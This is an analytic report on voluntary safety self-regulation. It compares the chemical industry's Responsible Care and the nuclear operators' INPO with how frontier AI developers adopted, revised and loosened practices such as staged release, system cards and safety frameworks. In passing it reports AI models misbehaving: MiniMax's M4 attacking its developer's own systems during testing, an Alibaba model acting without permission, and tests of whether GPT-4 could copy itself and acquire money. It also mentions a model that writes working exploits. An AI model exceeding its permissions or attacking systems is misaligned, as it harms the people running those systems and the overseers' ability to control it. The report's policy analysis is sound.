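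Because only members faced this requirement, researchers could compare how members and non-members changed after 2005. If members had cut their emissions by 20 percent and similar non-members by 15, for example, researchers would attribute the five-point difference to certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Accidents are rare at any one plant, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

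These results suggest that audits may not be enough to make a voluntary code work. One likely reason is that auditors make a firm's conduct easier to observe but cannot themselves penalise the firm if it does badly. A plant can also pass an audit while polluting as much as before if the auditors check procedures rather than emissions.

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King argues that effective programmes need both impartial checks and some coercion, from campaigners or from the threat of government regulation. The chemical association added impartial checks. King also cites a federal report that credits his research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise", but the certification studies are less encouraging.

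The association's own figures do not settle the matter, partly because its emissions figures do not compare members with other companies. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. It also reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2 percent since 2017, while the number of facilities reporting them rose by 14 percent. The council's web page *Protecting the Environment* instead gives a fall of 6 percent between 2017 and 2023, with a note about improvements in the data.

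### The nuclear operators' institute

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities that owned America's nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and sets standards for running them. No law required this, though the presidential commission that investigated the accident suggested that INPO could be suitable for the role. Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO.

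INPO has about 300 staff and borrows about 60 more people from the industry, according to an interview with one of its executives (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). The teams it sends to plants include people who have run reactors. When they find a weakness, they record it and its causes, then work with the plant to fix it. Between visits, INPO monitors each plant's data and decides which of four levels of attention the plant needs. Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, calls this process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

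INPO keeps its evaluations private but shares them with chief executives, who must attend a meeting to discuss them, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). An executive with a badly run plant therefore has to face competitors who know what the inspectors found. The chairman of American Electric Power said he always knew what was going on at the company's two nuclear units, but knew less about two of its coal units. Chemical executives also met often, but they had only their own companies' self-assessments to discuss.

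Insurance adds a financial penalty. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of nuclear plants share the cost of a very large accident at any one of them. Jack Devanney, a nuclear blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, argues that this shared liability drove the utilities to create INPO, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho (2026) makes a more cautious claim in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that insurers use INPO's standards as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Chemical insurers did not distinguish between plants in this way after Bhopal.

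The government holds the strongest sanction. King and Lenox (2000) report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". INPO also accredits the training programmes that federal rules require utilities to have. Three of the five members of the panel that renews accreditations come from outside the utilities, and the NRC checks the process every year.

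### How much credit INPO deserves

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits self-regulation with much of the transformation of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. The United States has not had another accident of that kind, but severe accidents are so rare that this record proves little by itself. If they happened once every 20 years on average, there would be about a one in ten chance of going 47 years without one.

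Events that happen more often are a better guide. According to Camacho, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect on the country's reactors in 1998 and concluded that it had reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased time at full power. In 2020, INPO set a goal of halving, within ten years, the number of events that could lead to something worse, and it says it has beaten its target every year. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, because INPO collects the data and shares the details mainly with its members.

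There is also no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to adopt a code at the same time, which makes the code's effect hard to identify. The regulator tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Jeff Place, the INPO executive whom Gallier interviewed, gives the utilities' own staff most of the credit.

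Utilities also had their own reasons to improve safety. Place estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a plant that breaks down less often earns more. King and Lenox add that government regulation limited competition between utilities. A utility that spent more on safety was therefore less likely than a chemical company that did the same to lose business to a cheaper rival.

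The best evidence that INPO adds something comes from the regulator. In *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission conference transcript, the agency's director of operations, Michael King, recalls plants that met every federal requirement but where INPO had detected a decline that the agency had not yet seen. King works closely with INPO and gave no numbers. Still, inspectors who find problems the government has missed do more than the chemical association's self-assessments did.

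INPO probably helped, but in circumstances that made it easy to do so. The comparison with the chemical industry supports the view that sanctions matter, but it can't show how much, because the nuclear industry also had fewer firms, less competition and a stronger regulator.

### Reactor start-ups

INPO dealt with few newcomers in its first four decades. Utilities brought dozens of reactors into service in the 1980s, but they had ordered them before the Three Mile Island accident, and they ordered almost none for decades afterwards. Now dozens of companies, many of them small and founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build reactors. In 2026 the Department of Energy authorised several of them to run test reactors under a pilot programme, outside the NRC's usual licensing process.

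In April, Camacho asked the nine companies in the pilot whether they would join INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, a looser tie than full membership. The last column shows which of them had started a self-sustaining nuclear reaction by 4 July, according to the National Reactor Innovation Center's *Industry Accomplishment*.

| Company | Position in April 2026 | Reactor running by 4 July? |
|---|---|---|
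| Natura Resources | Already in the programme | No |
| Oklo | Hoped to join, perhaps in 2026 | No |
| Aalo Atomics | Too early to commit fully | Yes |
| Deep Fission, Last Energy | Possible, no commitment | No |
| Radiant, Terrestrial Energy | Replied without an answer | No |
| Antares, Valar Atomics | No reply | Yes |

Deployable Energy, which started a reactor on 30 June under a related programme, was not among INPO's suppliers in April either. So none of the first four start-ups to get a reactor going was in INPO's supplier programme three months earlier. At least two of the four tests ran at practically zero power, so they posed far less danger than a working power station. By November five new designs had reached this stage, according to POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

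Some entrants have formed ties with INPO. In April, INPO counted 11 reactor vendors in its supplier programme, including newcomers such as X-energy and NuScale, and had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join as an operating member (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). TerraPower is building a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming under an NRC permit, and companies that take this licensing route must meet a federal training rule, which they can do through INPO's accreditation. As of January, INPO had not decided how to treat reactors that the Department of Energy authorises. The contrast fits the idea that the regulator brings firms into INPO, although TerraPower is also much closer than most of the other entrants to running a large power station.

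Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that start-ups question any expense that doesn't directly help them make money, and that they haven't yet seen how INPO improves reliability. They also worry about sharing designs with competitors. Place replies that a serious accident at any company's reactor would hurt them all. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan stalled plans for new American reactors.

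The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less, which Nieh justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That reasoning is sound only as long as INPO remains effective, and part of INPO's authority has come from the NRC's backing. Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to the new entrant Aalo, said the company could not fully commit to INPO's framework until it understood how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors.

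## Frontier AI: which later developers took up the first labs' safety practices

New AI developers, much like the reactor start-ups, must decide whether to adopt safety practices that a few earlier firms designed. But unlike a reactor company, they can also publish a model's weights (its trained parameters). Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't monitor what they do with it or take it back.

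### The practices and who began them

The oldest of these practices is staged release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

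By 2023 OpenAI was also testing for dangerous capabilities before release and publishing the results. That March it released GPT-4 with a system card, a report on the model's risks and the tests used to assess them. Outside specialists had tried to get the model's help with weapons and hacking. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire money. The centre's testing team later became METR, which now also compares developers' safety frameworks.

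Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three frameworks cover the risk that a model could help someone develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

A framework centers on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises to add safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is reached when a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Before a release, testers measure how much the model helps with the difficult steps, often using a version that Anthropic has not trained to refuse. If the model falls clearly short of the threshold, ordinary safeguards are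 enough. Otherwise, Anthropic has to protect the model's weights better against theft and block dangerous answers before release. It took these steps for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

### Entry at the frontier and entry a few months behind

Building the world's most capable model still takes an enormous amount of computing. The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated this for the research group Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, partly by counting cooling units in satellite images. They put Horinger at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.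 Colossus 2 would then have the equivalent of about 1.1 million. Assuming a price of $15,000 per H100-equivalent, its chips alone would cost about $17 billion.

One data centre is a poor measure of a whole country, and two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, but the supply of chips supports the same conclusion. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

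Following a few months behind is much easier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the release date of each major open-weight model with the date when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a common index.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
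| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

As of 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and still the best open-weight model. The real gap is probably longer, since the leading labs may reach a given score privately well before they release a model that does. The gap also depends on the skill. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

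Few new developers have reached the frontier since 2023, but many more have come close, most of them Chinese. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China reported that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with the leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairmen want to limit this trade, but some of their evidence came from the companies themselves. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

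Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them. In DNA synthesis, customers can reward a supplier for screening by buying from it. Airbnb has no payment to withhold from Alibaba, though it could switch to another model. It also runs Qwen on servers in the United States, where Alibaba can't watch for misuse. Benchtop DNA synthesisers similarly move the risky activity from the supplier's premises to the customer's.

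### What became of staged release

Staged release protects the public only until somebody else builds and publishes an equivalent model. In August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two graduate students at Brown University published a replica of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that others could easily do the same, so withholding theirs would achieve little. OpenAI published the original less than three months later.

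In 2020, OpenAI began offering its larger models as an online service, which let it look for misuse and cut off users. In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but someone posted them online within about a week. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the model's successor.

The leading labs returned to withholding models in 2026, this time because of the risk that they would be used for hacking. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working attacks for some of them at under $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release. Five months later, in September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai (Zhipu) could build complete attacks at a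 level comparable to Mythos Preview.

On these figures, holding back a model gained about six months in 2019 and five in 2026. That time is useful if software makers spend it fixing the flaws the withheld model has found. It would help much less against biological weapons, where defences take longer to build.

The House chairmen conclude that Chinese models no longer lag safely six months behind in cybersecurity, yet Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months for the same Chinese developer. Epoch AI's estimate comes from an index of several tests, whereas the chairmen cited one developer's finding about one skill. That skill may matter more than the index to someone planning an attack.

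Some later developers have begun to release their models in stages. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company had removed material about hacking from the training text and from the exercises it used to improve the model. This suits an open-weight model better than training it to refuse. The chairmen say a user can strip away refusals for a few thousand dollars in computing, but teaching a model a skill it never learned should cost more.

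Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models, this standard would let Moonshot publish anything up to the level of the best one, and the limit would rise each time an American lab released something stronger. Eleven days also gave outsiders little time to prepare.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, went further with its M4 model in December. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that M4 had broken published cryptographic schemes and attacked MiniMax's own systems during testing. MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and plans to offer them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. Ma wrote for the *Global Times*, a state newspaper with an interest in presenting Chinese firms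 as responsible. Even so, MiniMax's reported decision to limit the release after a dangerous test result is roughly what OpenAI did in 2019, and MiniMax had far better evidence of danger.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting weights from theft and reporting on safety. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. No one had the job of checking whether the companies complied.

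Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) attempted such a check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

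| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent, and the average for all 16 companies was 53.3 percent. Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with 11 companies scoring zero.

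A developer's size and its place at the frontier seem to matter more than when it signed, which agrees with the cost-and-share argument. The gap between the first two groups could suggest that founders took the norm more seriously than those who joined later, but Inflection signed with the first group in July 2023 and scored only 36.7 percent, the same as Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI. The other six companies in the first group averaged 74.4 percent. They were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI.

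The choice of questions also explains some of the gap. Several of the September signers mostly build on other companies' models, so they have few valuable weights to protect and little reason to publish how they protect them. Such firms gained on other questions. For example, a company that makes no audio or images received full marks on the question about labelling them.

The scores also measure what companies publish, though only one of the eight commitments was about publishing. A firm that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose how gets zero for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but think it fair to judge public promises by public evidence. None of the 16 companies was Chinese, and neither xAI nor Mistral had signed the commitments, so the study leaves out most of the developers that entered later.

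### The Seoul commitments

More of the later developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including xAI, Mistral and Z.ai, promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one. Four more companies signed later.

The deadline had some effect. Meta published a framework in February 2025, and xAI published a draft that month and a full version in August. By March, 12 of the 20 signers had frameworks.

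The 12 documents have much in common, but METR (2025) found substantial differences. xAI and Magic, a start-up that makes coding models, rely heavily on benchmark scores to decide whether a model is dangerous. Outsiders can check a benchmark score more easily than a panel's judgement, but a model can score badly and still help a determined person cause harm. Nvidia and Cohere pay more attention to the risks of particular uses than to catastrophes. That may suit Cohere, which sells to businesses, but it means a count of frameworks combines promises about different hazards.

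The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has since had seven outside experts grade each of nine developers on the evidence available by 3 June 2026. The overall score is on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Signed at Seoul? | Framework by June 2026? | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | 2.66 |
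| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

The three firms that began the practice have the best frameworks and the highest overall scores, although all three have since weakened some of their promises. Of the six other firms, only Meta and xAI had published anything that counts as a framework.

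Mistral and Z.ai were 16 months overdue with their safety frameworks. Geography does not explain Mistral's delay, since it is based in France and has signed the European Union's code of practice. The institute's reviewers say Mistral's leaders play down the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them. Z.ai's chief executive signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and Z.ai was the only Chinese firm to answer the institute's survey. But American government testers found its September model to be the best at hacking of any open-weight model so far, so the absence of a framework matters more there than at a firm with a weak model.

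The overall scores are partly subjective. The institute set no fixed weights, and its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The columns on signing and publishing are much stronger evidence because they are factual.

DeepSeek has since moved out of the bottom group in one respect, by publishing a risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will sort its unreleased models into three tiers, L1 to L3, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). Ma reports that the most advanced models will face stricter requirements before release. If the policy counts as a safety framework, six of the nine developers now have one.

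DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so it wasn't keeping a promise. The four risks it lists closely match those in the European code, which suggests that it had foreign rules or customers in mind, though it may have just borrowed a convenient list.

### Having a framework and following it

xAI shows how little a published framework can mean. The institute's reviewers found no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about release, and nobody with clear authority to make such decisions. They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI got a D for its framework, while Z.ai and Alibaba got a D− without having one.

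xAI is also a counterexample to the idea that former employees carry a norm with them. Elon Musk, who founded it in 2023, had co-founded OpenAI, and several members of the first team came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They knew the practices well. Habit may protect a norm among engineers who handle a hazard every day, as with congestion control, but decisions about whether to release a model belong to a few people at the top.

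Alibaba and Z.ai both got a C− on harm that had already occurred, while Meta got a D− and xAI an F. Reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave and for dealing properly with an incident in which a model acted without permission. They marked Meta down largely over children's safety and xAI over sexual images that its Grok chatbot had produced. These grades show that publishing a framework is a poor sign of how careful a company is in general, though not that frameworks fail at their own task, since they mainly deal with catastrophes.

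Even for the better firms, most evidence of compliance comes from the firms themselves. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had implemented most of the safeguards in their frameworks, but the institute could not verify this. Its reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. None had run a trial to measure how much its current flagship model helps people do harm. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code also relied on self-assessment for its first 15 years.

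Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that they had shared such information, but it did not disclose which firms had shared what. The institute found no sign of similar sharing by xAI or Mistral.

System cards are easier to check, because a developer either publishes its test results or doesn't. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results from nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match published results to 31 of the 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and only nine of those had results by launch. SemiAnalysis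 found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

The 3.6 percent figure probably understates how common the practice is among the models that matter most. It gives small or specialised models the same weight as flagships, and it includes models from before system cards were common. Companies may also have run tests that they kept private. Even so, nine results published by launch, across nine companies and more than five years, are too few to call the practice normal among these firms.

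### China's commitments and rules

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by a domestic industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses and be more open about their work, but they did not promise to set thresholds at which they would hold a model back.

Their main obligations come from the state. Rules in force since 2023 require providers of AI services to remove unlawful content, correct the model that produced it and report the matter to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that this reporting system isn't directly tied to catastrophic risks.

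Chinese officials' concerns have since widened. In July 2026 the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models, partly because of concerns about data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). In September the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), in which it warns that AI is starting to improve itself and raises the possibility that AI development could escape human control. The framework includes principles for grading risks, but it is guidance with no penalties.

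In October the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. Publishing a model's weights makes them available abroad, so such a rule could cover open-weight models, depending on how officials draft and apply it.

Chinese courts also put some pressure on developers. The Supreme People's Court's guidance requires a claimant suing a chatbot provider to show fault as well as harm. Under the official commentary, providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. A provider that ignored a well-known safety practice would presumably find it harder to show that it had taken enough care.

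The institute's reviewers attribute the Chinese firms' ratings largely to these rules. They describe leaving extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity". That is a little harsh, because following the regulator is sensible where the regulator has covered the hazard. In 2026, though, China had guidance on biological weapons and loss of control but few binding requirements for developers.

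### Why open-weight developers reject some of these practices

Open-weight developers have reasons for departing from the first labs' practices. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in 2024 that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and would prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. A hospital with a limited budget and confidential records might well prefer a free model on its own computers to a foreign company's service.

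The model does help defenders, but attackers get it on the same day. A hospital has to find its security flaws, fix them and test the fixes, while an attacker needs only one flaw that the hospital missed. The House chairmen cite reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026. One case can't show which side gains more overall, especially since fixes that prevent an attack rarely make the news.

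Developers that trail the frontier can also repeat the Brown students' argument that withholding a model is pointless when people can already get something as good. This argument is stronger when the existing model is also open. A closed model with the same score comes with filters and monitoring, and its users can lose their accounts. An open version removes these safeguards, so it can add to the danger even if it is no more capable.

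Giving a model away also makes commercial sense for a newcomer without Google's customers or data centres, because it can win users quickly. The House chairmen add that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state investors help to sustain developers through heavy losses. A Chinese firm that kept its best model closed would lose some official favour and its best way to find customers abroad.

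These reasons apply to restrictions on access. A developer can't monitor a model's users or stage its release indefinitely and still be an open-weight developer. But it can test the model for dangerous abilities and publish the results before releasing the weights. This matters more for open-weight models because the developer can't correct a mistake after release. DeepSeek has accepted this in principle with a new policy that requires an assessment before release. The other Chinese developers could adopt the same rule and still give their models away.

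## Frontier AI: how the first labs changed their own commitments, and what became law

The three companies that first wrote safety frameworks revised them while later developers were writing their first ones. All three tightened some parts but also made some safeguards depend on what competitors do, so a newcomer that ignores the norm can now lead these companies to loosen their own safeguards.

| Company | Earlier position | Later position | What it tightened |
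|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models whose risk it scores "medium" or lower after safeguards | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Reports on the design of its safeguards, alongside those on models' abilities |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: add safeguards as models reach set levels of ability | February 2025: may follow its own protocols only if others in the field adopt similar ones | September 2025: added harmful manipulation to the risks it tests for |
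| Anthropic | September 2023: pause if safeguards are not ready in time | February 2026: no promise to pause alone | Regular risk reports, with provision for outside review |

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes four conditions on its clause about rivals. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly admit the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level (presumably than the rival's).

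The case for such a clause is much the same as the one the Brown University students made for publishing their copy of GPT-2, that a safeguard achieves little once people can get the same ability elsewhere. This is a fair argument about misuse but a poor one about accidents, because each additional carelessly controlled system could cause an accident of its own. If each careless developer had a 2 percent chance of losing control of a model (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of three such developers would do so is nearly 6 percent.

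Several people criticized the clause, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, argues more broadly that the new document isn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI set no clear standard for how sure it must be that its safeguards work and had not yet worked out its response to the most dangerous level of ability.

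Using the clause would be erosion, because the trigger would be a competitor's conduct rather than a finding that the hazard is smaller. But OpenAI would have to announce that it was using the clause, which is better than quietly cutting back on safeguards.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The company thought that other rules and society at large could handle persuasion better. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, objects that the most extreme level of persuasion in the 2023 version was far beyond anything society could deal with, even with warning. Fortune mentions research in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories, which shows that the ability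 isn't always harmful but not that the danger had shrunk. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. OpenAI's change had no obvious competitive motive and no new evidence of safety behind it, so it doesn't fit neatly under erosion or revision on evidence.

Google DeepMind's condition is looser than OpenAI's and does not set out the same four steps. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers use them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others follow. Google also had trouble with the simpler norm of publishing a safety report at release. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and published one some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google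 replied that it was honouring them and that the first release had been experimental. If companies can postpone a safety report by calling a widely available model experimental, the report is much less useful as a warning.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic loosened its promise in stages. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 the company added a footnote under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral promise.

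How firm that promise was is disputed. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Participants in an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued over whether earlier writing about such commitments meant that one company would pause alone. One side pointed to the escape clauses and to the hope that voluntary policies would lead to regulation. The other replied that a promise to delay "if needed" would be strange if it carried the unstated condition "unless others carry on". The second side's reading seems closer to what an ordinary reader would have understood in 2023.

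Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and the old policy's strongest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve without the rest of the industry. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

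Because that last reason is competitive, the change is mostly erosion. Anthropic did have new evidence beforehand that its thresholds were hard to measure and its highest security level was out of reach, but this evidence concerned the policy rather than the hazard. Models were becoming more dangerous, which was why Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 nine months earlier. Nobody had concluded that frontier AI was safer than feared, whereas experts had concluded this about recombinant DNA before NIH relaxed its rules.

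A developer can still have good reason to abandon a promise to pause. If one careful developer stops while four careless ones continue, the world may end up with the same dangerous models and no careful developer at the frontier. The cost-and-share argument assumes that a firm's precaution does the same amount of good whatever its competitors do, but a pause loses much of its benefit if others carry on. The weakness of this defence is that every developer can use it, including the careless ones, who presumably don't think of themselves as careless.

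According to TIME, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Outsiders cannot easily check either judgement.

In return, Anthropic gave outsiders more information. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what its new Risk Reports must contain, when it must publish them, how much it may redact and how it will choose external reviewers. These rules make Anthropic's conduct easier to observe, though readers now have to keep track of frequent revisions to the policy. The second version came thirteen months after the first, whereas Anthropic issued five versions from 24 February to 8 July 2026.

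### The criticism of autumn 2026

The pause promise came up again nine months later, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it within a week.

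In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety contrasts Anthropic's safety branding with its attempt to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists the Center's three charges: that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a strength, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

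The charge about pausing is accurate. However, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", even though Anthropic announced the February change in a public post. The signatories, who include safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible, also have very different complaints. Some also have commercial interests at stake. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, now runs another AI company.

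Some of the criticism came from people who had worked inside the labs. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month (*AISN #81*) also reported the views of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science. Like Coxon, Hubinger thought the danger serious. He personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, but judged current models to be low-risk.

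By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left too, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). Robinson's departure affects how far to trust voluntary reporting, because outsiders rely on those reports to judge the company. Still, his resignation shows that an informed person was alarmed, but not which safeguard failed.

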